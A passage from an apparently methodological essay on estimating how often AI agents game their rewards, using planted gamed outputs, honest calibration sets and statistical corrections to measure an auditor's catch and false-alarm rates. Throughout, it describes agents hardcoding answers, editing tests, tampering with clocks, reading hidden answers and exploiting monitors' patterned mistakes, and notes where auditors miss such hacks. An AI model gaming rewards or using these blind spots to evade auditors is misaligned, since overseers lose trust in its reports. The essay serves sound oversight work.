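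Treating every such run as a gamed seed would have produced a badly wrong sensitivity. Suppose 100 agents receive the answer and 40 of them use it. An auditor that flagged exactly those 40 would be perfect, but its measured sensitivity would be 40%. Investigators therefore need evidence that an agent used the answer before they count its run as gamed. In one natural run that Mohl and colleagues examined, the agent found the official fix in a repository's version history and copied it, including the explanatory comments. An agent that used an answer from its instructions without saying so might leave no such evidence, and an auditor that reads only the transcript may have no way to catch the gaming.

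*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by planting exploits and recording when an agent uses them. The agents play text-based games and have access to a simulated file system. In 13 single-player games, a hidden file contains the answer, and in five of these the visible source code also contains an exploitable bug. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the bug lets a player put a larger disc on a smaller one. In eight two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. The software logs each of these actions by a fixed rule, without a judge.

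Across 12 models, agents used the planted bugs in an average of 35% of trajectories, read the opponent's instructions in 18%, opened the hidden answers in 13% and edited the opponent's input in 4%. A trajectory is a series of games that the agent plays with its memory intact. Nobody told the agents to cheat, so their behaviour is closer to natural gaming than prompted misbehaviour is. Three of the models never opened a hidden answer, however, so they would supply no seeds of that kind. Most models hacked more often when the puzzles were harder, so an investigator who needs more seeds could raise the difficulty.

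Roth and colleagues measured how often agents hack but did not test an auditor. To measure an auditor's sensitivity with their method, an investigator would give it the transcripts without the log, then compare its verdicts with the log. Some cases would remain unclear even with the log. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. If an agent reads the answer and still loses, its output is honest under the definition used here. The prompts for the main comparison didn't forbid reading other files, so the investigator must decide beforehand whether doing so counts as gaming. Seeds from word games and puzzles would be a poor match for an audit of coding agents, but the same method could produce seeds from coding tasks.

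### When the answer key is wrong

Planting one defect can create another by accident. Xue tested language-model auditors on records of trades proposed by AI agents, some of which broke a limit on the size of a position. To make a harder version of these cases, Xue changed one field, the position the agent had originally intended to take. That position then no longer matched the approved one, and a second rule required the record to explain any such difference. The record now broke two rules, but the answer key listed only one, so an auditor that reported the unexplained difference lost marks for a correct finding.

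Xue first took the auditors' lower recall on these cases for a preference for a different reading of the record, and only later noticed that the auditors were pointing to a second real defect. In the new test, two separately written programs check every rule, and a case is included only if the violations they find match the answer key exactly. Each of 100 source cases appears in three versions, with zero, one and two defects. This method can guarantee the answer key only for rules written as code, so a person still has to check any planted defect that breaks a rule the programs don't cover.

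Even with a correct key, the second defect made the first harder to find. In five of six combinations of auditor and data source, the auditor reported the first defect less often when the record also contained the second, though only three of the drops were statistically clear. The median change over all six was 27 percentage points. For an auditor that only labels whole runs as gamed or not gamed, an accidental second defect can instead raise the measured catch rate. If the auditor would catch one kind of gaming 50% of the time and another kind 70% of the time, independently, it will flag 85% of runs that contain both, so a test meant to measure the first kind would give 85% instead of 50%.

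The clean versions turned out to be just as important as the seeded ones, because an auditor that flagged everything would catch every seeded defect. Of the two auditors, deepseek-v4-pro named both defects in 78 of the 100 two-defect cases, while GLM-5 did so in only 23. But deepseek-v4-pro also reported defects in 98 of the 100 clean cases, compared with 45 for GLM-5.

A seed can also turn out to be honest. Suppose 10 of the team's 200 seeds don't meet the definition, and the auditor treats them like any other honest output. It will flag 152 of the 190 real seeds and perhaps one of the other 10, so its measured sensitivity will be about 76% instead of 80%. The team should therefore reread each seed the auditor misses before counting the miss. They should also reread some of the seeds it caught, because checking only the misses would remove errors that lower the measured sensitivity and leave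 those that raise it.

### Human reviewers miss more when gaming is rare

Seeds raise the share of gamed outputs, which can change how well people perform. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues attributed most of the effect to people becoming less willing to report a target when they rarely find one, rather than less able to see it.

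If people who audit transcripts behave the same way, a test set in which half the outputs are seeds will overstate how much they catch in a real audit. Suppose reviewers catch 93% of gamed outputs in such a test but only 70% in the real audit, where 1% of outputs are gamed. Among 10,000 outputs, they would find 70 of the 100 gamed ones. An investigator who divided 70 by the measured sensitivity of 93% would estimate about 75 gamed outputs, a quarter too few. These experiments used images that take seconds to search, so the size of the effect could be quite different for people reading long transcripts.

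It is safest to keep seeds about as rare as natural gaming, but that requires a lot of reading when people do all of it. If 200 seeds are mixed into 10,000 ordinary outputs, of which 2% are gamed, about 3.9% of all the outputs are gamed, which is still low enough that reviewers will seldom see one. The effect should matter less when people read only what a language model has flagged, because a quarter of those outputs are gamed in the running example. It should matter most for people who search the cleared outputs, where only 0.4% are gamed. A language model that reads each transcript in a separate session can't learn from experience that gaming is rare, although its instructions might include that information.

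The 2007 study also found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback partly remedied the problem, helping people keep looking carefully in later sessions where targets were rare. A team could give its reviewers similar practice before an audit, as long as it does the same before the seeded test and uses different examples.

### How many seeds are enough

A sensitivity measured on seeds is a proportion, so it has a sampling error like any other. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it behaves sensibly in small samples and near 100%. If the auditor catches k of n seeds, the interval is

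(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 catches out of 50, the first term is 41.92 / 53.84 = 77.9% and the second is 10.9 points, so the interval runs from 67% to 89%. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, breaks down when the auditor catches everything, because it gives an interval of zero width. Zhai and colleagues' auditor caught all 12 of its seeded defects, and the Wilson interval still extends down to 75.8%.

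The table shows the interval for several numbers of seeds when the auditor catches 80% of them. The last column shows the running example's confirmed rate of 1.6% divided by each end of the interval, ignoring sampling error in the confirmed rate.

| Seeds caught | Interval for sensitivity | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 1.7–2.7% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% | 1.8–2.4% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 1.8–2.2% |
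| 160 of 200 | 74–85% | 1.9–2.2% |
| 400 of 500 | 76–83% | 1.9–2.1% |

Going from 50 seeds to 200 halves the width of the interval. Seeds beyond 200 barely improve the estimate of the implied rate, and doubts about whether the seeds resemble natural gaming will usually matter more.

Intervals for single kinds of gaming are much wider. In the seeded audit above, the auditor caught 20 of 40 tampered clocks, which gives an interval from 35% to 65%. If the team can add more seeds, it will learn more from tampered clocks than from hardcoded answers, where 92 catches out of 100 already give an interval from 85% to 96%.

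These intervals are correct only if the seeds are independent tests, and often they aren't. A team might write ten exploits and make 20 variants of each by changing names and numbers. An auditor that recognises one variant will probably recognise most of the others. If the correlation between its verdicts on two variants of the same exploit is 0.5, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be with independent seeds. The 200 seeds then give about as much information as 19 independent ones, so the correct interval is close to the one in the first row of the table, not the fourth.

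Seeds from planted exploits have the same weakness. When Roth and colleagues let agents play ten games of Wordle in a row with their memory intact, an agent that had opened the hidden answer once almost always did so again. Ten hacks from one series may look nearly identical to the auditor. It is better to take one hack from each of many series, or to treat each series as a single seed.

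## Checking whether the catch rate on planted outputs holds for natural gaming

An investigator can measure how often the auditor catches seeds, but needs to know how often it catches natural gaming. Using the seed catch rate for natural gaming relies on the transport assumption that the auditor errs as often on the audited outputs as on the calibration set (the outputs of known status used to measure its errors). A confidence interval doesn't account for the error if this assumption fails. It only reflects how much the catch rate would vary across samples of seeds from the same source, so 2,000 seeds from an unsuitable source give a narrow interval around the wrong catch rate.

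The catch rate on planted outputs may not hold for natural gaming because planted outputs can only come from kinds of gaming that somebody already knows about, and people often know about a kind because an earlier auditor could detect it. Planted outputs made by prompting a model to cheat have a further weakness, because the model may cheat openly and even mention the instruction. *Steering RL Training* points out that many studies prompt or train models to hack, although hacking in the wild often appears without either. METR had little success with its own prompted examples.

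Medical researchers call the problem spectrum bias. A test looks better than it is when the people used to evaluate it are easier to classify than the people who will later take it. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* demonstrates this with blood tests for COVID-19 antibodies. The investigators evaluated the tests on 4,185 people from the general population, then recalculated the results using only the 615 whose antibody levels, on a separate laboratory measure, were either close to zero or very high. Every test looked better on these clear-cut cases. One gained nearly 10 percentage points of sensitivity, and another about 7, which took it to 100%.

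Some researchers prefer the name "spectrum effect", according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Similarly, a catch rate of 95% on obvious gaming may be a good estimate for obvious gaming, and is wrong only when applied to all gaming. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, add that a test typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a population where the disease is rarer. Most audits apply a catch rate measured on a test set full of gaming to ordinary outputs that contain little of it.

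Easy cases can also lead a team to set the threshold too high. *Stringent thresholds in SARS-CoV-2 IgG assays lead to under-detection of mild infections* explains that laboratories often set the cutoff for a positive result using blood from people ill enough to go to hospital. A team that sets its auditor's suspicion threshold using blatant planted outputs could similarly miss subtler gaming.

### Sensitivity as an average over kinds of gaming

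Suppose each gamed output belongs to one kind. Let w_k be the share of natural gaming that is of kind k, and Se_k the auditor's sensitivity to that kind. The overall sensitivity is then a weighted average:

Se = w_1·Se_1 + w_2·Se_2 + … , where the weights add up to 1

The catch rate on planted outputs is an average of the catch rates for each kind of gaming, weighted by that kind's share of the planted outputs. It can differ from the catch rate on natural gaming because the planted outputs contain a different mix of kinds, or because planted outputs of a given kind are easier to catch than natural ones.

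Suppose an auditor catches 95% of obvious gaming and 44% of subtle gaming, and 70% of natural gaming is subtle. Its true sensitivity is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.44, or about 59%. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are gamed, the auditor catches 57 of the 60 obvious cases and about 62 of the 140 subtle ones. If a second review makes no mistakes, the confirmed rate is 1.19%. An investigator whose planted outputs were all obvious divides this by 0.95 and reports about 1.25%, when the true rate is 2%. The correction adds 0.06 percentage points when it should add 0.81.

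The estimate is 0.593 / 0.95 = 62% of the true rate, however common gaming is, so a true rate of 10% would appear as 6.2%. The next table varies the share of subtle gaming. Its last column assumes that about 29% of the gaming in the seed set is subtle, which gives the 80% catch rate of the running example.

| Natural gaming that is subtle | True sensitivity | Estimate of a true 2%, obvious seeds (95%) | Estimate of a true 2%, mixed seeds (80%) |
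|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.00% | 2.38% |
| 25% | 82% | 1.73% | 2.06% |
| 50% | 70% | 1.46% | 1.74% |
| 70% | 59% | 1.25% | 1.48% |
| 90% | 49% | 1.03% | 1.23% |
| 100% | 44% | 0.93% | 1.10% |

The top right-hand figure is too high. If a team fills its seed set with ingenious exploits but the model it audits only games its reward crudely, the team will underestimate its auditor's catch rate and overestimate how often the model games.

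### How far catch rates move

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, converted examples from eleven public datasets to a common format and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. Two of these datasets, METR's MALT and a collection of coding-agent transcripts called TRACE, consist of long exchanges in which an agent uses tools. On these two, the four strongest detectors that covered all six datasets had true-positive rates (the share of gaming they caught) 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower than on the other four. The 95% interval for each difference lay entirely above 20 points.

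Lowering the threshold would not fully fix this, because the detectors also became worse at ranking gamed transcripts above honest ones. For three of the four detectors, the published figures imply slightly higher specificity on MALT and TRACE, so they lost accuracy by missing more gaming, not by raising more false alarms. If a detector caught 90% of the seeds but only 64% of natural gaming, a drop of 26 points, the corrected rate would be 29% too low.

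The cause of the fall is unclear because, as Quan and colleagues stress, the source, the task, the transcript length, the mix of gaming and the way people obtained and checked the examples all change together. The comparison also doesn't set natural gaming against planted gaming, since the TRACE examples came from prompting and MALT contains both prompted and unprompted runs. The easier group includes an unprompted dataset of tampering with reward code, and the four detectors classified at least 98% of its transcripts correctly, so natural gaming can evidently be blatant. But the test left out 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts because they were too long, and an audit of real agents would have to read runs like those.

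The kinds of gaming that were hardest to detect also differed between detectors. The four strong detectors were least accurate on interference with the test environment (54% to 72%), although this category had at most 43 examples. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector, was 79% accurate on that category but only 58% accurate on reward tampering. A team therefore can't rely on a study of a different auditor to learn which kinds of gaming are hard for its own auditor to detect.

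*Terminal Wrench*, the dataset from Bercovich and colleagues, gives a cleaner comparison because the hacks stay the same and only the evidence changes. A judge based on GPT-5.4 scored 3,632 hacks by three models against 2,352 legitimate runs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agents' full reasoning and 44%, the figure mentioned earlier, when it could see only their actions. The worked example above uses that 44% as a plausible value for gaming that leaves little evidence. If a team's planted outputs included revealing reasoning and the natural gaming included none, these two catch rates would lead the team to estimate a true rate of 2% as about 1.1%.

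Neither figure measures sensitivity to natural gaming, because all the hacks in *Terminal Wrench* came from agents instructed to look for them. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) shows that such an instruction can make hacks easy to detect. A simple classifier that only counts words, reading just the first two actions of each run, separated hacks from honest runs with an AUC of about 0.97 (the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run). The GPT-5.4 judge had the same AUC when it read whole transcripts, including the reasoning. The classifier did not need to understand the hack because the instruction was visible at the start of the run.

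The dataset also has a version of the hacks that is meant to be free of such references. Belenky and colleagues screened it with a language model and found that 1,246 of the 3,632 transcripts (34.3%) still alluded to the assignment. It isn't clear that this helped the judge, which caught 62% of the hacks in this version overall and 71% in a smaller test set that excluded the flagged transcripts, though the two sets differ in other ways. Their own detector, a small model trained on the cleaned transcripts, depended far more on the agents' words. It caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but 9% without access to the reasoning.

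A direct test of the transport assumption would give one auditor both natural and planted examples of gaming from the same tasks. HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), has the data for such a test. It was built from agents' attempts at 13 machine-learning research tasks and contains 41 runs with natural hacks and 128 in which a language model planted the hack. Eight monitors had to identify the exact commands that made up each hack. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of those commands in the average run, and the others found between 33% and 69%.

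These scores average over all 169 runs, so they don't show whether planted hacks are easier to find than natural ones. Natural hacks make up only a quarter of the runs, so a pooled score of 73% is compatible with any score on them from 0% to 100%. The scores are also stricter than an audit needs, because a monitor that finds one of two offending commands scores 50% on that run, even though flagging the run would be correct.

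Separate scores for planted and natural runs would help, but the natural set has limitations. Li and colleagues report that agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and that the natural hacks covered only a few types. As with some of MALT's runs, a language model found the candidates, which favours hacks that such models recognise. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the eight monitors under test. There are also few natural runs, so if an auditor caught 80% of the planted runs and 60% of the natural ones, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

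### Correcting for the mix of kinds

If the seeds are representative within each kind but come in the wrong proportions, the investigator can correct each kind separately. A reviewer sorts the confirmed cases by kind and divides each count by the auditor's sensitivity to that kind. In the example with 70% subtle gaming, the audit confirms 57 obvious cases and 62 subtle ones. The corrected counts are 57 / 0.95 = 60 obvious cases and 62 / 0.44 = 141 subtle ones, for a total of 201 gamed outputs, almost exactly the true number.

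Weights taken from the confirmed cases would be wrong, because the auditor's errors distort the mix. Subtle cases make up 70% of the gaming but only 52% of the confirmed cases. Weights of 48% and 52% would give a sensitivity of 68% and an estimated rate of about 1.7%.

Correcting by kind works badly for a kind that the auditor hardly ever catches. If the auditor catches 4 of 40 seeds, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 4% to 23%, so each natural case it finds could represent from 4 to 25 gamed outputs. If it finds no natural cases, the method estimates zero for that kind. The method also doesn't correct for natural examples being harder to catch than seeds of the same kind. For example, someone who plants hardcoded answers as a bare list of numbers will learn little about how often the auditor catches hardcoding spread through several plausible-looking functions.

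An investigator who is unsure how common each kind of gaming is in natural outputs can report the rate by assuming all of it is the kind the auditor catches least often. In the earlier seeded audit, the auditor caught 92% of hardcoded answers, 80% of edited test files and 50% of tampered clocks. With a confirmed rate of 1.6%, the true rate would be 1.7% if all the gaming were hardcoding and 3.2% if it were all clock tampering. Any mixture of these three kinds gives a rate in between, apart from sampling error.

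That sampling error can be large, because the worst kind often has few seeds. If the sensitivity for clock tampering is 35%, the lower end of its interval, the upper figure rises from 3.2% to 4.6%. Choosing the lowest of many measured sensitivities also tends to understate how well the auditor performs. If an auditor truly catches 80% of each of ten kinds, and the team tests it on 20 seeds per kind, the lowest of the ten results will typically be about 65% by chance alone. A team that has tested many kinds on few seeds each should plant more seeds of the kind with the lowest result before publishing a rate based on that result.

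### Keeping the seeds current

As people discover new natural cases of gaming, these can replace old seeds, which keeps the test closer to what models now do. But if every new seed is something the auditor flagged, the auditor will catch nearly all of them again, and the measured sensitivity will rise towards 100% whatever the true figure is. Better seeds come from user complaints, implausibly high scores, or people reading outputs that the auditor cleared.

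Reading cleared outputs is slow. In the running example, 40 of the 9,350 cleared outputs are gamed, so a reviewer would read about 234 of them to find each new case, which would take 39 hours at ten minutes per output. Refreshed seeds also lag behind the model, because they are based on gaming that somebody has already found. If the team changes its seeds between two audits, it can't tell whether a change in the catch rate comes from the auditor or the seeds. Keeping a fixed set alongside the fresh one and reporting a catch rate for each solves this last problem.

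A team that uses its new cases to improve the auditor should check that the improvement carries over to gaming outside those cases. Quan and colleagues trained a small detector on five of their six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the AUC on five of the held-out datasets by between 0.005 and 0.24, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on the sixth. A test using planted outputs that resemble the training examples would not have shown this drop.

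### Measuring again for each model

A catch rate measured on one model's gaming may not hold for another's. When the judge in *Terminal Wrench* could read the agents' reasoning, it detected all three models' hacks about equally well, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.98. When it saw only their actions, the AUC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4, 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Terminal Wrench* suggests that some models' hacks are easier to recognise from their actions. If so, using the same catch rate to correct every model's estimate would overcorrect some and undercorrect others, which can reverse a ranking.

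Investigators can build a separate seed set for each model from that model's own gaming, but the models that game least supply the fewest seeds. Prompting them to game only partly makes up the shortfall. Even when told to look for ways around the task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 runs, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An investigator with only ten natural cases from a model can't precisely estimate the auditor's sensitivity to that model's gaming, but may still notice if the auditor misses eight of them.

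The auditor's sensitivity most urgently needs to be measured again after a developer has trained a model against the auditor's verdicts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with an accuracy of 70% or 90% suppressed hacking as well as, or better than, real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. This is probably because a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit. A sensitivity estimate made before such training may therefore be much too high afterwards, even if the auditor hasn't changed.

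### Gaming that nobody has thought of

Seeds can't measure an auditor's sensitivity to a kind of gaming that nobody has thought of. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of the known kinds and none of the unknown ones, and the investigator, correcting for 80% sensitivity, estimates a gaming rate of 2%. If unknown kinds make up a fifth of all gaming, the true sensitivity is 64% and the true rate is 2.5%. If they make up half, the true rate is 4%. Planting more seeds can't show which figure is right, because seeds contain no information about the unknown share. For the same reason, the rate calculated from the auditor's sensitivity to the kind it catches least often is an upper limit only if the list of kinds is complete.

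An auditor may catch some kinds of gaming that its designers never imagined. A rule that looks for edited test files will find nothing else, but a language model given a general definition of gaming might recognise a new example. A team can partly test this by leaving one known kind of gaming out of the auditor's instructions and examples, then planting outputs of that kind. If the catch rate for that kind drops from 80% to 30%, the auditor was relying on those instructions and examples. The catch rate on truly novel gaming could well be lower than this test suggests, because people had already managed to spot the omitted kind, and if the auditor is a language model, descriptions of it may have appeared in its training data.

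## Measuring and reducing false alarms on honest outputs

A team that has measured its auditor's sensitivity still needs the specificity, and when gaming is rare an error in the specificity does far more harm. Solving the earlier formula for π gives the corrected rate:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the running example, the estimate is 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%. If the team believes specificity is 96% when it is really 95%, it will report 3.3%. If it believes specificity is 94%, it will report 0.7%. One point of error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 points, because the error applies to the 98% of outputs that are honest and dividing by 0.75 then enlarges it. One point of error in sensitivity moves the estimate by less than 0.03 points.

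In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) describe a survey that went wrong in this way. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive, and after adjusting for demographics the researchers reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. The test had returned negative results for 399 of 401 blood samples known to be negative. Two errors in 401 are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 1.8%, which would produce about 60 positives among 3,330 people who had never been infected. Gelman and Carpenter's own interval for the infection rate is 0% to 1.8%.

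The researchers later added data from 13 studies of the test's specificity. Gelman and Carpenter argue against simply pooling such studies, because the results weren't consistent with a single false-alarm rate. An auditor's false-alarm rate could similarly vary between sets of tasks. It also varies between auditors. The detectors that Quan and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates ranging from 2% to 35%.

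### Finding outputs known to be honest

Most outputs are honest, but someone has to read them to confirm it. For MALT, METR had people confirm 1,014 runs as benign, and it reports its monitors' results only on runs that people had reviewed. Even a set of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If an auditor flags 50 of 1,000 honest outputs, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. If the apparent rate of gaming is 6.5%, the corrected rate could then be anything from zero to 3.5%.

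Medical researchers can sometimes use samples that cannot be positive. *Ethnoracial Disparities in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in a Large Cohort of Individuals* took its 274 negative samples from blood collected before 2020. The nearest equivalent in an audit of coding agents is a run in which the agent had no access to the tests, the answers or the internet, and so could hardly have hardcoded the answers. But such runs also lack innocent behaviour that looks suspicious, such as opening a test file to check the output format, so an auditor will probably raise fewer false alarms on them than on ordinary honest runs.

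Hidden tests can also help identify honest outputs. On problems with sound tests, Gabor and colleagues found only one reward hack that passed every hidden test, a run in which Gemini altered the test script but still submitted a correct solution. However, a set of only passing outputs contains no honest failures. Of the Claude Code runs they classed as legitimate on those problems, 46% were incorrect. An auditor may well find a failed attempt full of special cases more suspicious than a clean solution.

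METR's main results have a similar gap, because they cover only hacks and entirely benign runs. They leave out runs that people had labelled for other behaviour, such as giving up early. An agent that gives up early hasn't gamed its reward, so in an audit of ordinary outputs, a flag on that run counts as a false alarm. At the same threshold, the false-alarm rate of METR's reward-hacking monitors on all honest runs could be higher than the 5% it measured on the benign ones.

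### When the honest set hides gamed outputs

Suppose a team treats 1,000 runs as honest without reading them, because nobody has noticed anything wrong. Suppose also that 6% are in fact gamed, which is about the label error METR expects among its unreviewed runs. The auditor flags 48 of the 60 gamed runs and 47 of the 940 honest ones. The team counts all 95 as false alarms and measures a false alarm rate of 9.5% instead of 5%. The corrected gaming rate in the running example becomes (0.065 − 0.095) / (0.80 − 0.095), or about −4%.

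A negative rate can mean that the sensitivity or specificity is incorrect for the population under study, but in a small audit it can also arise by chance. Lewis and Torgerson allow only the first explanation. With the running example's rates, an audit of 200 outputs gives a negative estimate about one time in six, even when the team knows both error rates exactly. With 10,000 outputs, chance is not a plausible explanation for −4%.

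Lower levels of contamination are more dangerous because the result looks reasonable. If 1% of the supposedly honest runs are gamed, the measured false-alarm rate is 5.75% and the corrected gaming rate is 1.0%, half the true rate. If 2% are gamed, the corrected rate is zero. The same thing happens whenever a team takes a random sample of its ordinary outputs and presumes them honest. The auditor flags the same share of that sample as of the audited outputs, so the corrected rate is zero however common gaming is.

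The team can fix most of this by rereading only the flagged runs in its honest set. In the example with 6% contamination, a careful reader would remove the 48 gamed runs from the 95 flagged ones. That leaves 47 flags among 952 runs, or 4.9%. The 12 gamed runs that the auditor cleared are still in the set, but they barely change the denominator. Gabor and colleagues checked their judges' flags by hand in this way, so their false-alarm counts are fairly reliable. Each of the seven judges wrongly flagged between one and four of 296 honest submissions.

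However, the reader must not defer to the auditor. If the reader also removes 10 of the 47 honest runs because the auditor's explanations sound convincing, the measured false-alarm rate falls to 3.9% and the corrected rate in the running example rises to 3.4%.

### What sets off false alarms

Auditors can also read the false alarms to find their causes, and a few may account for most of them. Gabor and colleagues' GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm on problems with sound tests, because a legitimate solution contained an adjustable parameter. Their hidden tests wrongly flagged programs that were correct but slow, or that missed one unusual case. Their rule for edited test files flagged six runs in which Gemini had deleted the test script after solving the problem, probably because it had learned in training to clean up after itself.

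In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values, then used a rule to label whether the agent in each run had rechecked a result. A person also labelled 81 of the runs and confirmed only four of the 16 in which the rule found rechecking. The other 12 were false alarms, and all of them arose because the rule counts any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent is stuck in a loop. The rule and the person still agreed on 83% of runs, because most runs contained no rechecking and the rule usually labelled those correctly. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from one model, so the rule would be a poor way to compare models.

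After fixing such a fault, the team needs fresh honest outputs to measure the new false-alarm rate. Adeniji and colleagues revised a different detector after a first round of review, and it then agreed with the reviewer on all 19 runs where they could compare the two. They treat this agreement as an upper bound because they had used the same runs to guide the revision.

Sometimes the auditor lacks the evidence it needs. In *BenchShield*, the judge that flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs had no record of what happened on the host machine or how the reward came about. A transcript shows what an agent attempted, but the auditor may also need the grader's source code to tell whether the attempt could have affected the score. Giving the auditor that code might remove false alarms that changing its instructions would not.

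### Reviewing every flag

The usual remedy for false alarms is to have a person review every flag. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the auditor's, the false-alarm rates multiply, just as the sensitivities do. With a reviewer who has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the whole procedure has

- a sensitivity of 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%
- a false-alarm rate of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

In the running example, the reviewer reads 650 outputs and upholds 144 of the 160 correct flags and about 10 of the 490 false ones. The reading takes 108 hours at ten minutes per output, but afterwards the corrected rate hardly depends on the exact false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were zero or 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would move only to 2.1% or 1.9%.

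The 40 gamed outputs that the auditor cleared never reach the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer would leave the sensitivity at 80%.

"Independent" here means that, among honest outputs, the reviewer is no more likely to err on those the auditor flagged than on the rest, and that the same holds among gamed outputs. Lewis and Torgerson consider this assumption reasonable for medical tests only when the tests rely on different biology. Otherwise, among people with the same disease status, the chance that both tests are positive is the product of each test's chance of being positive, plus a covariance term. In their example with three tests on 200 subjects, they estimated a disease rate of 36.2% when they allowed two of the tests to be correlated among diseased subjects, and 18.3% when they assumed independence.

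A reviewer who reads the auditor's argument first is unlikely to be independent, because they have already been shown which lines look suspicious and how to read them as cheating. If such a reviewer upholds 20% of false alarms instead of 2%, and 95% of correct flags instead of 90%, the confirmed rate is 2.5%. A team that corrects this rate with the figures for independent errors will report 3.3%.

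There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is for agent transcripts. In Adeniji and colleagues' study, the person who checked the rule's labels could see them and confirmed every label in one step in 67 of 90 runs, which the team acknowledges favours agreement. Two other people then labelled a random sample of 40 runs without seeing the labels. On rechecking, one of them agreed with the rule about as much as the first reviewer did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The other's kappa was −0.18. The two had a kappa of only 0.29 with each other, so the question may simply have been hard.

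Hiding the argument doesn't guarantee independence either, because some honest outputs look like gaming to any reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly condemns 2% of all honest outputs would condemn 196 of the 9,800 in the running example. If all 196 were among the 490 that the auditor flagged, the reviewer would uphold 40% of the false alarms, and the procedure's false-alarm rate would be 2% instead of the 0.1% expected if the errors were independent. A second language model that reads the same transcript may be no more independent than a second test based on the same biology. Asking the same model again can also fail to improve accuracy. In *BenchShield*, the majority verdict over three readings was right about 36% of the time, the same as a single reading.

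The team should therefore measure the reviewer on honest outputs that the auditor has flagged. The auditor flags about 50 outputs in a set of 1,000 honest ones, and the team can slip these into the ordinary review queue without the auditor's argument. If the team has no such outputs, it can at least try a pessimistic figure for the share of false alarms the reviewer clears. *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* did this for a pair of antibody tests, with one scenario in which the second test clears only half of the first test's false positives. If the reviewer also clears only half of the auditor's false alarms in the running example, the false-alarm rate is 2.5% and the confirmed rate is about 3.9%.

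### Flagging when any auditor does

A team worried about missed gaming can instead run several auditors and flag an output if any of them does. Gabor and colleagues did this with five language-model judges, hidden tests and a check for edited test files. If the errors are independent, the miss rates multiply, so two auditors like the one in the running example miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of gamed outputs. But an honest output must now pass both auditors, and the chance of that is only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. The next table assumes independent errors and the same reviewer as before.

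| Procedure | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Outputs to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 80% | 5% | none |
| One auditor, then review | 72% | 0.1% | 650 |
| Either of two auditors | 96% | 9.8% | none |
| Either of two auditors, then review | 86% | 0.2% | about 1,150 |
| Any of five auditors | over 99.9% | 22.6% | none |
| Any of five auditors, then review | 90% | 0.45% | about 2,420 |

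Combining auditors this way and then reviewing their flags catches more gaming but takes more reading time. Without the review, the raw rate becomes much less accurate when gaming is rare. With five auditors and a true rate of 2%, it would be about 24%. Real auditors will gain less than the table suggests if they tend to miss the same outputs. All seven of Gabor and colleagues' judges missed at least two hacks on problems with faulty tests, which may mean they share blind spots.

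### Where to set the threshold

Many auditors give each output a suspicion score, and the team decides how high the score must be to flag the output. METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because that produced about as many false alarms as its researchers could review during an evaluation. This makes sense for catching individual cases, because each missed hack could inflate a model's evaluation score.

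To estimate a rate, the auditor doesn't have to be right about each output. Patrone and Kearsley (2022), in *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, show that a team can count the outputs whose scores fall in any chosen range, as long as it knows what share of gamed outputs and what share of honest ones fall there. The best range is the one that minimises the sampling variance of the corrected rate, which for n audited outputs is

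p(1 − p) / ( n·(Se + Sp − 1)² )

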